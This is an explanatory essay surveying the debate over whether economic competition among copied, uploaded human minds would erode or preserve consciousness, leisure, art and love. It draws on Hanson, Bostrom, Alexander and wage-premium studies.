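# Whether competition among uploaded minds would preserve or erode human values

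## What uploaded minds are and why they would compete

Whole brain emulation, often called mind uploading, is a proposed technology for running a particular person's mind as software. Engineers would scan the person's brain in fine detail, build a computer model from the scan, and run the model on sufficiently fast hardware. The resulting mind is called an "upload" or "em". Nobody has made one, and a human one is probably decades away.

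Mind uploading has produced a small literature in economics and philosophy, mostly because anyone with spare hardware can copy software. If people could copy the minds of skilled adults in the same way, the number of minds could grow as fast as factories made computers, and the minds that devoted the least to anything except work might multiply fastest. Writers disagree about how that would affect consciousness, leisure, art, love and cooperation.

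### From scan to running mind

*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), written after a workshop at Oxford University, is still the standard technical account of how to emulate a brain. Researchers would first preserve a brain chemically, cut it into very thin slices and image every slice under a microscope. Workshop participants generally agreed that the images would need to resolve details of about 5 by 5 by 50 nanometres. Software would then trace each neuron from slice to slice, find the synapses (the junctions where one neuron signals another) and estimate how each part responds to its inputs. A computer would run the resulting model, updating the state of every part from moment to moment, and connect it to a real or virtual body and surroundings.

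Uploading a mind would not require a theory of how brains produce thought. In *If Uploads Come First*, the economist Robin Hanson (1994) compares it to moving a program to a new machine, which a programmer who knows the language can do without understanding what the code does. Without such a theory, nobody would know how to leave out the person's memories, tastes and loyalties, so an emulation would carry them over along with the person's skills.

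Emulation depends on what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation, which means that there is some level of detail, perhaps the synapse, below which the finer workings stop mattering to the behaviour of the whole. They accept that emulation is infeasible if no such level exists. They also distinguish degrees of success. An emulation might do a human job so well that acquaintances could not tell it from the original, but this would not settle whether it had any experiences or whether it was the same person. The economic argument for competition requires only that emulations can do the job.

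*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes an emulation, which reproduces the internal causes of a person's behaviour, from a simulation, which imitates only the outward behaviour. Its example of a simulation is a language model trained on a person's diary. The model can reproduce the person's style and opinions, but if someone asks it about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it will probably make one up. An emulation would find the memory or report that it had none. The difference matters for values because an economy of copied minds would be full of situations that no diary covers.

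### How far the work has come

Complete wiring maps at the level of synapses exist only for small animals, such as the worm *C. elegans* and the fruit fly. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the largest densely mapped piece of mouse brain is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex with about 120,000 neurons. The largest human piece is about the same size, or 0.00007% of the brain, and proofreaders had fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 cells. Recording a living brain is even harder. No team has recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons individually and at the same time. Mapping costs have fallen from an estimated $16,500 per neuron for the first worm map to about $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae. At $100 each, mapping the 86 billion neurons in a human brain would still cost $8.6 trillion.

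In September 2026 Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* presented a complete map of a male fruit fly's brain and nerve cord, the largest brain map so far. Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system* reported that it contains over 166,000 neurons and that software engineers already had it running the video game Doom. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, explains that nobody has uploaded a fly, although such demonstrations led some people to think so. The map gives the number of connections between neurons, but not the exact strength and delay of each synapse or the electrical properties of each cell. Most of the demonstrations whose code he could find also lacked a full loop from sensation to movement.

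Neuroscientists do not agree on how much of that missing detail a scan would need to capture. *What are memories made of?* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2025) surveyed 312 of them. About 70% agreed that the brain holds long-term memories mainly in the pattern of its connections and the strengths of its synapses, but there was no clear consensus on which features or scales are critical.

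The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* (May 2026) estimates that a full emulation of a fly or larval zebrafish is three to eight years away, and that a human one is "a few decades" away. These estimates come from people who work on the problem, but the human figure is little more than a guess. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) describes a more ambitious plan to train a model of the human brain on data that scientists will spend five years collecting. It also notes doubts about whether the project is feasible or useful. A model that only learned to match such data would count as a simulation on the definition above.

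### What changes when a mind is software

Most of the detail about how uploads might live comes from *The Age of Em* (Hanson, 2016), which applies standard economics to a world full of them. Their most important property is that they can be copied. A new copy starts with all the original's memories, habits and values, though the two then diverge. It can start work at once, whereas a human child takes two decades to raise and may reject everything its parents believe.

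An uploaded mind can run at different speeds, and Hanson expects the cost of its hardware to rise roughly in proportion to speed, from a millionth of human speed to a million times human speed. An hour of subjective experience would therefore cost about the same at any speed, so running faster would not let a mind escape scarcity. An hour of daydreaming would also cost as much as an hour of drafting contracts, which is the source of the worry about leisure.

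Hanson thinks backups would be cheap enough for uploads to save one every five minutes of experienced time, so a hardware accident might erase only a few minutes of memory. He also expects many copies to run for a single task and then end, and he thinks most uploads would come to see the end of such a copy as forgetting an afternoon rather than as dying.

Editing is more limited. If people still understand brains poorly when uploads arrive, they can make small tweaks to a mind but cannot redesign it. Hanson's 1994 essay suggests that someone could also try the software equivalent of drugs or torture on a saved mind, rerunning the experiment from the same starting point until something worked. He does not advocate this but suspects that someone would do it if it were profitable.

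Because uploads have no biological bodies, they can be very poor without ever feeling hunger or sickness, and they can spend their free time in very comfortable virtual surroundings. They can reproduce by being copied, so they do not need to have children. Hanson thinks the wish for children might be the hardest human value to change, even though raising a child would be a bad investment compared with copying an adult.

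### Why copying pushes income down

Hanson uses the example of a contract lawyer; the numbers here are invented. Contract lawyers earn $100,000 a year, and an uploaded lawyer needs $5,000 a year for hardware and power. If she agrees to be copied, the copy can easily repay the loan that funded its creation. Lenders therefore fund more copies, and the added competition lowers the going rate to $60,000, then to $20,000. One more copy still covers its costs at those rates, so copying continues until the rate is a little above $5,000. Training adds little to the cost of each copy. If training the lawyer costs $300,000 and 1,000 copies split that cost, each pays $300.

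The lawyer might refuse to make copies who would earn less than $40,000, but once another capable upload accepts $6,000, that upload's copies take the work. Hanson argues that a few such uploads are enough to push pay down, so long as they cannot conspire to keep it up. He told Gizmodo that, as a general rule, pay falls to the cost of the hardware, plus the training cost divided by the number of copies, plus whatever it takes to get two productive uploads to compete for the job. The book estimates more loosely that once people have scanned about 1,000 humans who compete for jobs, and found about 1,000 useful tweaks, almost all wages end up within a factor of four of the cost of hardware and utilities. For the lawyer, that means no more than about $20,000.

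This is Thomas Malthus's prediction that population growth would keep people at subsistence income, which is just enough to stay in existence. It has failed for humans in recent centuries because economies grew faster than populations. Bostrom (2009) puts global growth at about 3% a year for the economy and just over 1% for population. With copying, the number of minds could grow faster than wealth.

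The argument assumes that copying is not heavily restricted. Governments could restrict it, though Hanson thinks this would take strong global coordination and a lot of surveillance. He also assumes that uploads arrive before machines of human-level ability. Otherwise, cheaper software might do the lawyer's work, and her copies would have nothing to sell. That order now looks unlikely because human emulation is still decades off, so the scenario is best read as an account of what would happen if uploads did come first. Even if each mind earned little, total wealth could still rise, and much of it would go to whoever owned the hardware and the loans.

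### Selection, fitness and "adaptive"

Selection is the process by which variants that leave more copies or last longer make up a growing share of a population. Among the contract lawyers, for example, willingness to work for $6,000 becomes the normal attitude without any lawyer changing her mind. Fitness is the expected rate at which copies of a variant appear and persist in a given environment, and a trait is adaptive if it raises fitness in that environment.

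An upload can be fit without wanting copies of itself. Hanson's lawyer is neutral about having more of herself around, but the lender wants another copy of her. Fitness in such an economy would depend heavily on what employers and lenders will pay for, and also on how long one waits before counting the copies. Hanson expects uploads who copy themselves wildly, just because they like the company, to become numerous for a while and then lose out to lineages that earn better long-run returns on their investments, including investments in skills and leisure.

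An upload can be fit without its success being good. Hanson imagines thieves who steal one copy of an upload and run millions more as tortured slaves. That upload is extremely fit by the definition above. In *The future of human evolution* (2004), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues against the belief that evolution tends towards more worthwhile forms of life. He describes futures in which evolution keeps producing complex and intelligent organization while gradually eliminating "all forms of being that we care about". It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and assume that a trait is good because it is unfit. Present-day human preferences about having children do not maximize fitness, as Bostrom notes in his 2009 essay, but that is no evidence that they are noble.

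### What "human values" covers

Hanson's 1994 essay uses "values" for all preferences, desires and moral convictions. That definition works for predicting behaviour but is too broad for judging losses, since a new attitude to overtime would count as a change of values. *Uploading Brain into Computer* (Feygin, Morris and Yampolskiy, 2018), which asks whom to upload first, borrows a tidier list of ten types from psychology: power, achievement, hedonism, stimulation, self-direction, universalism, benevolence, tradition, conformity and security. Some of these, such as achievement, seem quite safe from competition.

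From here on, "human values" means the narrower group of things that the dispute is about: conscious experience; activities that people enjoy for their own sake, such as leisure, art and play; love and friendship; and moral norms such as honesty and fairness.

Consciousness differs from the other members of the group because, on many views, it is less something minds prefer than a condition for anything to matter to them. The others can disappear in two ways. An upload who loves painting might be replaced by uploads who have no interest in it, or might keep loving it but never have time to paint. Evidence that the desire would last therefore would not show that uploads could act on it.

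### Three questions and four views

Arguments about this subject often treat three questions as one: whether a trait survives, whether it keeps its share of resources, and whether its loss would be bad.

An upload could survive on very little money. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* of Hanson's book describes a hypothetical upload who retires with $10 in savings in a world where running at normal speed costs $100 a year. Running at a thousandth of normal speed would cost 10 cents a year, which 1% interest on the savings would cover indefinitely. The retiree's values would survive, but with almost none of the world's resources. Hanson expects something similar for people who choose not to be among the highly copied. They could grow richer every year while their share of total wealth and population shrank, leaving what he calls "a rich but marginalized lineage". That could satisfy someone who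 only wants there to be painters somewhere in the future, but someone who cares about what most of the future consists of would have lost nearly everything.

Whether the loss would be bad is a separate question. Hanson points out that the highly copied uploads would have chosen many poorer copies over one rich one, much as parents choose children over a life of leisure, and that they would see nothing wrong with the result. Their approval settles the question only if the minds that selection produces are the right judges.

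Four views organize most of the debate:

- The erosion view, which Bostrom set out in 2004, is that unchecked competition could strip away consciousness and enjoyment wherever they do not pay their way.
- The usefulness view is that love, play, rest and trust help minds to work well, and would survive for that reason.
- Hanson's dreamtime view is that many present values depend on a temporary period of wealth and will give way to more adaptive ones.
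- The patience view is that a mind with almost any values has reason to work and save now in order to have more to spend on them later, so competition need not favour one set of values over another.

The erosion and dreamtime views make many of the same predictions. They differ more over how bad the predicted outcomes would be. Bostrom calls his scenarios dystopian, while Hanson thinks being an em would seem good to most ems.

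## The case that competition would strip away what people value

In his 2004 paper on human evolution, Bostrom argues against an optimism he calls the Panglossian view, after the tutor in Voltaire's *Candide* who thinks everything happens for the best. People who hold this view point out that life has progressed from unconscious replicators to minds with language and reason, and then to societies with longer lives and higher incomes. They conclude that further evolution, whether of genes, ideas or technology, will probably keep producing good results.

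The view has had defenders. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) cites physicist Max Tegmark's account of a debate in which Google co-founder Larry Page treated digital life as the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution. Bostrom argues that nobody has good grounds for this kind of confidence. He says he is not predicting either of his two bad scenarios, which makes his claim easier to defend but weaker than readers sometimes assume.

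### Past progress as evidence

One of Bostrom's doubts is that past progress may have been luck. Billions of years of progress don't rule this out, because nobody could have observed the alternative. He supposes that on 99.9% of the planets where life begins, it dies out before producing anyone able to wonder about its origins. Every observer would still live on one of the remaining planets and look back on an unbroken run of success. Observers would see the same thing if life nearly always succeeded, so the observation gives no reason to prefer either hypothesis.

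Bostrom concedes that the details of evolutionary history might contain evidence that avoids this problem. The argument also gives little reason to discount evidence from the last few centuries, since people would have been there to notice if living conditions had got worse.

He is more concerned that the trend could stop being good, even if the rise of intelligent life was close to inevitable. To isolate this possibility, he sets aside sudden catastrophes and futures in which life becomes simpler.

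### Why present preferences may not last

Bostrom's next premise is that human preferences are in evolutionary disequilibrium, meaning that selection would favour different ones under present conditions. A man who wanted as many descendants as possible would donate to every sperm bank that accepted him, but hardly anyone does this. Selection gave people a desire for sex and a fondness for children, which used to be enough for reproductive success, but contraception has since weakened the connection between sex and offspring.

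Bostrom expects that if technology and society stopped changing, people's preferences would eventually adapt. People might come to want children for their own sake, or to dislike contraception, and a culture that prized large families might spread sooner than any gene. In his 2009 essay, he cites the Hutterites, an Anabaptist sect that opposes birth control and has kept growing, at about nine children per woman, even though many members leave.

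Small families and rising incomes are therefore a poor guide to what would happen if reproduction changed, and copying would change it suddenly. Bostrom thinks a population of uploads might double in days. A government that guaranteed each upload a minimum income without restricting copying would soon go bankrupt. Expanding into space would not help for long. Even if a civilization spread in all directions at the speed of light, the rate at which it gained resources would grow only with the square of time, while an unrestricted population would grow exponentially. Between years 10 and 20, for example, the rate of gain would quadruple, while a population that doubled every year would grow about a thousandfold.

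*Against the Empire* (2008) disputes that uploads would face this pressure at all. Its example is the society of uploaded minds in Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora*, where copying takes few resources, the galaxy is large and no one has a biological drive to multiply. It argues that these minds face no selection because their environment doesn't threaten them and they have no genes to pass on.

Most uploads might be content, but that would not stop a minority from multiplying. Selection can occur without a hostile environment, as long as some minds copy themselves more than others and resources eventually run short. Bostrom thinks it safe to assume that at least a few people alive today would upload, make many copies and give up leisure if that helped them multiply.

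Bostrom's remaining premise is about enjoyment. People like jokes, love, games, music, philosophy and sport for their own sake. He accepts that the dispositions behind these pleasures were adaptive for people's ancestors, but sees no reason to be confident that they will stay adaptive in a very different environment. He considers the hope that art and play would survive as costly signals, displays that are reliable because only the able can produce them, but is mostly doubtful. This premise is the most speculative part of the argument, and he supports it with two stories about how the pleasures could stop being adaptive.

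### The Mindless Outsourcers

The first story begins with uploads who copy themselves while neuroscience gradually improves. Researchers learn to isolate the parts of an uploaded brain that handle particular tasks, which Bostrom calls modules, and to connect one person's modules to another's. Modules that follow a common standard work together more easily and earn more, so everyone is pushed towards the standard. Firms then rent out modules. An upload rents an arithmetic module to do her accounts, later a language module to put her thoughts into words, and eventually an executive module that examines her goals and makes her personal decisions for her.

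Each purchase looks sensible and starts out voluntary, but competition can make it compulsory. Take the uploaded contract lawyer from the earlier invented wage example, whose going rate had fallen to just above the $5,000 a year that her hardware cost. Suppose a rival deletes her own language faculties and rents a shared module instead, which cuts her total costs to $4,500 a year. The rival can then charge $4,700, a price at which a lawyer who still composes her own sentences can't pay for her hardware. Bostrom compares such holdouts to people who knit their own cardigans, but these holdouts eventually lose their place in the economy.

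The survivors might be smaller than a human mind, such as a single module, or much larger, such as a vast colony of them. They might also be about as complex as a human mind but have a completely different design. Bostrom thinks most people would value the last kind only if it could have conscious experiences. People already treat corporations and states as useful arrangements with no welfare of their own, and feel no guilt about closing down those that serve no one. They also see nothing wrong with erasing a piece of computer code, or with a surgeon removing the part of a brain that causes seizures.

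He can therefore describe a society that is richer and more intricate than any before it but has nobody left to benefit. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence* he called such a society "a Disneyland with no children", a phrase that the blogger Scott Alexander took up in *Growing Children For Bostrom's Disneyland* (2014). Bostrom thinks it makes no fundamental moral difference whether a mind runs on neurons or silicon, so he does not object to minds being digital.

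Outsourcing mental functions and losing consciousness are separate steps, though, and Bostrom argues much more strongly for the first. A lawyer who rents an arithmetic module is presumably still conscious. Bostrom imagines that with enough outsourcing no one conscious would remain, but he does not show that a network of modules would lack experience, which is a question for the philosophy of mind.

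Some very demanding employers give their staff only as much holiday as they need to keep working. In *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith imagines consciousness becoming a similar perk under extreme competition, one that a cheaper worker could do without. The comparison works only if removing consciousness would lower costs without affecting the work.

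### All work and no fun

In Bostrom's second story, All-Work-And-No-Fun, the workers stay conscious but lose almost everything they might enjoy. In his example, the fittest behaviour is non-stop, repetitive labour to improve the eighth decimal place of some measure of output. An upload who stopped to play chess or see friends would do less of this work, so lenders would have less reason to fund copies of her.

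Bostrom considers whether such workers would suffer in a passage of *Superintelligence* that the website Qualia Computing reprinted in 2017 as *Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?*. Most people today report being fairly happy, averaging 3.1 on a scale from 1 to 4 in worldwide surveys. Bostrom thinks this is weak evidence that moderate happiness has been adaptive across many kinds of work and will remain so, because a mood that suited hunter-gatherers may not suit modified minds in virtual offices. Cheerfulness might have spread among humans mainly because it made people popular, in which case a worker without it could be more efficient.

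The software equivalent of drugs or brain surgery would make an upload's mood adjustable. In an unregulated economy, the owners of capital would do the adjusting, so a typical upload would feel whatever made workers most profitable. That might be joyful eagerness, in which case Bostrom says life could be close to paradise, with uploads working in mountaintop palaces or beside a lagoon. It might instead be a sullen or anxious fixation on avoiding mistakes. In his bleakest image, someone is running up a steep treadmill, and their next break, more than 49 years away, will also be their death. He says repeatedly that he does not know which of these is right.

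Bostrom thinks something would be lost even if the workers were happy. An employer could remove the suffering by making invoice-checking blissful, but the worker's life would still have no friendship, music or curiosity. He also suspects that pleasure and pain might both eventually disappear, because a very different kind of mind might be better motivated by something like an explicit utility function, a numerical ranking of possible outcomes, than by feeling good or bad.

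### Two senses of "outcompeted"

Bostrom uses the term "eudaemonic agents" for minds that keep consciousness and interests pursued for their own sake. The claim that harder-working or mindless rivals would outcompete them has two possible meanings. The rivals could gradually take over their resources until the eudaemonic agents die out, as usually happens when one organism displaces another. Or the eudaemonic agents could survive indefinitely, perhaps in undiminished numbers, but with a dwindling share of everything, like Hanson's rich but marginalized lineage.

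Bostrom counts the second outcome as a disaster even though nobody takes anything from the eudaemonic agents. Suppose they start with ten star systems and still hold ten when their rivals have filled 10,000. For Bostrom, the loss is what those 10,000 systems could have contained. He compares the rivals to a fire that consumes space, sunlight and matter that eudaemonic agents would otherwise have put to better use. Strict property rights would protect what the eudaemonic agents already owned, but not unclaimed territory, which by assumption the more efficient rivals would usually reach first.

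Bostrom is concerned with the total resources that eudaemonic agents end up with, so a falling share is not bad in itself. He mentions that property-owning robots without feelings might leave eudaemonic agents with a smaller fraction of a much larger total, and better off on balance. The shrinking share is a disaster only if eudaemonic agents would otherwise have reached those 10,000 systems and used them well.

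In any case, he doubts that the minority would be secure. Powerful rivals might rob it openly or get governments to pass laws that favour them. The eudaemonic population would also shrink, even without outside attack, if in each generation a few members lost interest in everything except growth and fewer changed back.

### Alexander's sequence of small changes

Bostrom's first scenario depends on neuroscience good enough to take a mind apart and recombine its parts. Alexander reaches a similar conclusion in his 2016 Slate Star Codex review of Hanson's book, but he assumes only the small tweaks that Hanson expects. Many of these tweaks would work like psychiatric drugs without the usual limits on their use. An upload has no body to suffer side effects, a tweak could act on one region of the brain and leave the rest alone, and a company could run controlled trials on thousands of copies of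 the same person.

Sexual desire might be one of the first things lost. Hanson himself suggests that uploads might suppress it, because sex takes time and attention and they would not need it to reproduce. He thinks many of the most productive uploads might accept the change. Alexander expects it to happen almost as soon as uploads exist, and points out that a high enough dose of the antidepressant Paxil can already suppress sexual desire in biological humans.

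Drugs such as Adderall help people concentrate, and their main drawbacks are addiction and damage to health. If an employer could produce the same effect in uploaded workers only where it was useful, switch it off at will and restore a damaged mind from backup, there would be little reason not to use it on every worker all the time. Alexander worries that such workers would lose even the leisure of letting their minds wander. He imagines an upload who begins to think about philosophy while drafting contracts. The employer could raise the dose rather than fire or delete the upload.

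The last change in the sequence is control of reward. Surgeons can already stimulate the brain's reward centres directly, which is known as wireheading, but the surgery is expensive. In an upload it would take a line of code. If uploads controlled their own reward, they could feel as good as they liked without any time off, and Alexander thinks arguments about leisure would become irrelevant. If employers controlled it, they could make workers want nothing except their current task. Hanson expects little slavery among uploads, partly because free workers are more productive and would cost no more than subsistence. Alexander replies that a slave is still better off than someone whose boss controls what they find rewarding.

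Most people would refuse this, but Alexander doesn't think their refusal would matter much, because an employer could look for the 1% who accept it and copy them. The same mechanism pushed down the contract lawyer's pay, and here it would erode workers' dignity.

How far the sequence would go depends on whether the altered workers do better work. Existing drugs can dampen desire and sharpen attention, but this is not evidence that a person would do better work for decades after losing most of their other motives. Such an improvement seems more plausible for checking invoices than for deciding what a company should do next.

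### The Ascended Economy

Alexander says he sees almost no interesting difference between a world of fully tweaked uploads and a world with no people. He calls the world without people the Ascended Economy, an idea inspired by the philosopher Nick Land. On Alexander's reading, Land does not consider it a dystopia.

His example is a company that makes batteries for electric cars. The inventor believes technology can improve human life, the workers want to support their families, and the chief executive wants a bigger yacht. A mother buys one of the cars to take her child to football practice. The company exists to make a profit, but everyone involved wants the profit, the wages or the battery as a means to something else.

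Suppose a company replaces its workers with robots, its inventor with an algorithm that searches for better designs, and its chief executive with business software, and each replacement raises profits. An automated investment fund then replaces the shareholders, and trucks that carry raw materials to other factories replace the customers. If every industry did the same, banks run by algorithms would lend to companies run by algorithms, which would produce goods for other such companies. This economy could open mines, build robots and perhaps colonize other planets. It would be growing by every measure used today, but nobody would benefit from it.

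Many readers asked how an economy could lose its consumers. Alexander tried to answer in a follow-up post, *Ascended Economy?* (2016). In his simplest model, one company turns steel into mining robots and another uses the robots to produce steel. Each accepts the other's product as payment, so the two could keep trading and expanding even if no one else wanted steel or robots.

Alexander then concedes that every chain of demand should lead back to a human want, because the first companies have to sell to humans, the next ones sell to those companies, and so on. Ownership should likewise lead back to human investors. Nobody has a reason to set up a closed loop on purpose, but one could arise by accident. Two pricing algorithms once drove the price of a book on fly genetics above $20 million without anyone intending it. And if there were a hundred layers of companies, each serving the layer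 below it slightly wrongly, the last could end up very far from anything a person wanted. Alexander does not know how much of an economy could go astray like this. He also does not expect the future to look this way, because he thinks superintelligent machines would probably upset everything first.

These concessions help the owners more than the workers. If every chain of demand ends with a human purchase, such as a mother buying a car, the economy still has a purpose, but the uploads who design the car's battery could be on permanent stimulants. Competition among workers is enough to produce the tweaks, even in an economy that still serves human wants.

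### What the case has to assume

All of these stories depend on there being something cheaper or more productive than an ordinary human mind. Bostrom admits there may not be. A mathematics module might work well only with a language module tailored to it, and both might need an executive module tailored to them, in which case the most efficient bundle could be about the size of a person. Economists have long asked a similar question about why firms do some jobs themselves and buy in others. But Bostrom finds no strong reason to expect the human bundle to stay optimal once people can copy modules freely and send large amounts of data between brains, since it may be the best design only for minds built out of neurons.

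Alexander goes further in *Growing Children For Bostrom's Disneyland*. He is "pretty sure" that fierce competition among minds that can edit themselves and each other "necessarily" removes whatever is not directly productive, including love, family, art and hobbies. He gives no detailed argument for "necessarily", and much depends on "directly". Sleep is not directly productive, but a human worker who never sleeps soon becomes useless. His conclusion follows only if minds can get whatever love and hobbies contribute to their work in some other way, using fewer resources.

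A better design must also be reachable from a human mind. If every partial step towards it made the worker less useful, gradual selection would not produce it, though engineers might build it in one jump. Kaj Sotala's *Technology will destroy human nature* (2012) gives a reason to expect that such designs will become reachable. Sotala argues that human traits have lasted largely because people could not change them. Nobody could merge two minds, rewrite their own desires or copy the best worker in an office, and technology may remove each of these limits in turn.

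Sotala's analogy is an experiment by the biologist Sol Spiegelman, who gave viral RNA the raw materials to copy itself and repeatedly moved some of the copies to a fresh supply. The RNA no longer had to infect anything or build a protective coat. Shorter strands copied faster, and after 74 rounds the survivors had lost most of their original length. Sotala expects competition to strip humans down in the same way and doubts that anyone can prevent it. The experiment shows how quickly selection can discard functions that are no longer useful, but Spiegelman supplied everything the RNA needed. Uploads would have to earn their hardware through paid work, so they could shed only what that work did not require.

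The case also depends on nothing blocking the spread of more competitive minds. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Guive Assadi names three things that could block it. A world government could ban practices it disliked. Without one, a group of powerful states might coordinate closely enough to do the same. Even without such coordination, defence might be so much easier than attack that a community could ignore its competitors and live as it wished. Assadi uses "evolutionary future" to mean one in which competition takes the world in a direction almost nobody would have chosen. He does not assume such a future would be bad, and he treats Bostrom's scenario, in which consciousness disappears, as a particularly extreme hypothetical case.

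If such a future is inevitable when all three safeguards are missing, its probability is at least

(1 − g) × (1 − c) × (1 − d),

where g is the chance of a world government, c the chance of strong coordination if there is no world government, and d the chance of a strong defensive advantage if there is neither. Someone who puts each at 50% should give an evolutionary future a probability of at least 12.5%. At 80% each, the minimum falls to 0.8%. Assadi recommends no particular numbers. His point is that dismissing the possibility takes a lot of confidence in at least one of the safeguards. People who think that minds with ordinary values could hold their own without any safeguard would reject the starting assumption, and then the formula sets no minimum.

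How well coordination would work depends on what the competitors want. Carlsmith thinks people often confuse two situations. In one, an arms race, both sides would rather spend less on weapons, so both gain from an agreement they can trust. In the other, the rivals are what he calls locusts, which want only to grow. A locust might burn up a whole galaxy to reach the next one slightly sooner, and offering it a deal to slow down would be pointless because it does not regard the burned galaxy as a loss.

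Alexander's tweaks could turn the first situation into the second. Uploads who take stimulants only because their rivals do would have reason to support a rule against stimulants, since they would all gain from it, but uploads whose employers had edited them to want only work would have no such reason. Assadi similarly argues that competition can change what the competitors value, so even if they later get the chance to stop it and choose their future, their values may have changed by then.

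## The case that human values are useful and would survive

Hanson agrees that uploads would be poor, hard-working and somewhat altered, but he doesn't expect competition to strip them of their human values. In an Overcoming Bias post, *Alexander on Age of Em*, he objects that Alexander has "too little respect for the functionality of human behaviors and mind design". In his view, love, rest and curiosity help a mind work, and an employer who removed them would usually get a worse worker.

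### Why repair might be cheaper than replacement

Hanson argues that mental traits exist because they helped people's ancestors compete in some earlier setting. The most competitive minds in an upload economy would not be exactly like present ones, but he thinks it makes more sense to "repair, reform, and repurpose" the existing parts than to throw out most of them and start again. Firms often treat old software this way, because nobody remembers what every part does and deleting one tends to break another.

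In his book, Hanson thinks uploads are unlikely to lose any big human capacity completely, because brains are so complex. He thinks it more likely that some inclinations would weaken, such as those toward art, sex and parenting. He expects the most entrenched features to last longest, such as those that support social interaction and those that humans share with most mammals. This forecast is only partly reassuring, since many people would count art and parenting among the things most worth keeping.

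Copying also makes a redesign worth more. A commenter on Hanson's post pointed out that any company would prefer an upload that did the same work with 10% less processing power, and that whoever developed it could license it to a whole industry. In the earlier invented example, the contract lawyer's hardware and power cost $5,000 a year. Saving 10% on a million copies of her would be worth $500 million a year, which would pay for a lot of research. So the expense of redesign would not protect a trait for long. Ignorance of how brains work might protect it for longer, but trials on thousands of copies would help to reduce that ignorance.

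Hanson denies only that thoughtless workers would be the most productive in the early em era, and he says he is not offering "any long term assurances". He thinks the whole era might last just a year or two by the calendar, though ems running at a thousand times human speed, which he considers typical, would experience that as one or two thousand years. In aleph.se's *Review of Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, Sandberg notes that something far more radical might soon follow, perhaps one of Bostrom's dystopias. Hanson and Bostrom could therefore both be right about different periods.

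### Rest, wandering thoughts and office politics

Alexander imagines employers using stimulant-like tweaks to keep workers fixed on a single task. Hanson replies that breaks seem to improve people's work whether or not they feel motivated, so a worker who never wanted to stop might still need breaks. A wandering mind loses time on the current task but may find a problem nobody had thought to look for. He adds that workers who attend only to their immediate tasks often lose out to colleagues who build relationships and handle office politics, and that love and sex can help with relationships.

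All of this is plausible for humans, and a faithful emulation would have the same needs. But copying would let an employer get the benefits of rest without providing much of it. Slate Star Codex describes an uploaded surgeon who has one good night's sleep, after which the hospital saves its state. The hospital runs a copy from that state until it gets tired, then deletes it and starts a new one. A company could do something similar with holidays. One upload would take every day off, and each morning the company would make a thousand copies of it, work them for 24 hours and delete them. Every copy would remember a life of almost constant leisure, yet about 99.9% of the uploads would be at work at any moment.

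Rest is as useful in this company as Hanson says, but hardly anyone rests. Competition can preserve a trait because it is useful, but not in the form or amount that people value. Much of what Hanson says in defence of human traits supports only the claim that they would survive in some form and amount.

Short-lived copies, which he calls spurs, would cut costs by a factor of two or three, but they would take whatever they learned from a task with them when they ended. In the comments on the economics site Econlib, he points out that workers in many jobs learn useful things about customers, tools and suppliers. A lawyer who advised one client for years would need to keep her memories, so she would also need ordinary sleep and time off. He still expects spurs to do most of the work.

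The argument from office politics is weaker, partly because of Hanson's other predictions. He expects all the copies of one person to form a "clan" with a shared reputation. Trust between clans and firms would then let workers concentrate on being useful instead of gaming their evaluations. He also expects uploads to flatter their bosses more and criticize them less, which is a social skill, but few people would mind losing it.

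Hanson also replies to Alexander that most of the people society celebrates are workaholics, so it would be odd to see nothing of value in uploads who resemble them. His example is Alexander himself, who wrote long essays while working full-time as a psychiatrist. Hanson doubts that drugs to stop Alexander's mind wandering would make him more productive overall. He may be right, but a clinic that copied Alexander to treat patients would have no obvious reason to pay for the hours he spent on essays. An upload living close to subsistence might have very little say in what it works on, whereas admired workaholics usually have some.

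### What love would be for

In *What Are Couples Made of?* (2024), Rotkirch explains that evolutionary theory treats couples as "reproductive contracts". On one common account, romantic love evolved as human children became needier, because it kept fathers around to help feed and protect them. Uploads who multiply by copying would have no helpless children to raise.

The desire for love would outlast this function for a while, since a scan would copy it along with everything else. Hanson notes that even eunuchs often wanted to marry. He considers whether tweaks might suppress desire or cheap simulated lovers might satisfy it. He thinks neither is likely to end pair bonding in the early em era, because pair bonding is so deeply embedded in human nature. He also says that a world without it would be harder to analyse. That is a good reason to leave such a world out of a book, but it doesn't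 make that world less likely.

Love would last under strong competition only if it made people better workers. Hanson expects uploads to be married more often than people today, because married people are more productive. Most of the relevant evidence concerns the marriage wage premium, which is how much more married men earn than unmarried men. In *What Is the Male Marriage Premium?* on Bet On It, Bryan Caplan, an economist and colleague of Hanson's, uses a figure of 44% and gives three possible explanations. Abler men might be more likely to marry, marriage might make men more productive, or employers might merely believe that it does. He cites a study of couples who married after an unplanned pregnancy, which found that about 90% of the premium remained after controlling for selection.

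Later studies disagree. Earlier researchers often compared each man's pay before and after his wedding, which removes any fixed difference between men who marry and men who don't. But this comparison is still misleading if the men who marry were already getting faster pay rises. Ludwig and Brüderl (2018), in *Is There a Male Marital Wage Premium?*, accounted for this in American data and found that marriage had no causal effect on men's pay. Ludwig reported the same result for cohabitation and fatherhood across five countries in FORS's *Socio-economic inequality and mobility* (2019). Killewald and Lundberg (2017), in *Marriage is useless (for wages)*, also found little sign that staying single hurts men's pay, though they caution that researchers can't assign marriages at random. In their data, the pay of men who divorced began to fall before the divorce.

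McConnell and Valladares-Esteban (2025) find in *On the Marriage Wage Premium* that marriage substantially raises men's wages. They attribute most of the effect to household specialization, in which one spouse concentrates on paid work while the other does more at home.

Neither result gives much reason to expect love to survive among uploads. If marriage raises a man's pay because his wife takes over the cooking and childcare, uploads would gain little from it, since they need no meals and rarely have children. If productive men are simply more likely to marry, employers who copied the most productive people would also copy their wish to marry. Love would then survive at first, but only because the people copied happened to have it, and a tweak that weakened it without affecting anyone's work could spread. Love would be more likely to last if companionship itself made people work better,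 but these wage studies do not isolate that effect.

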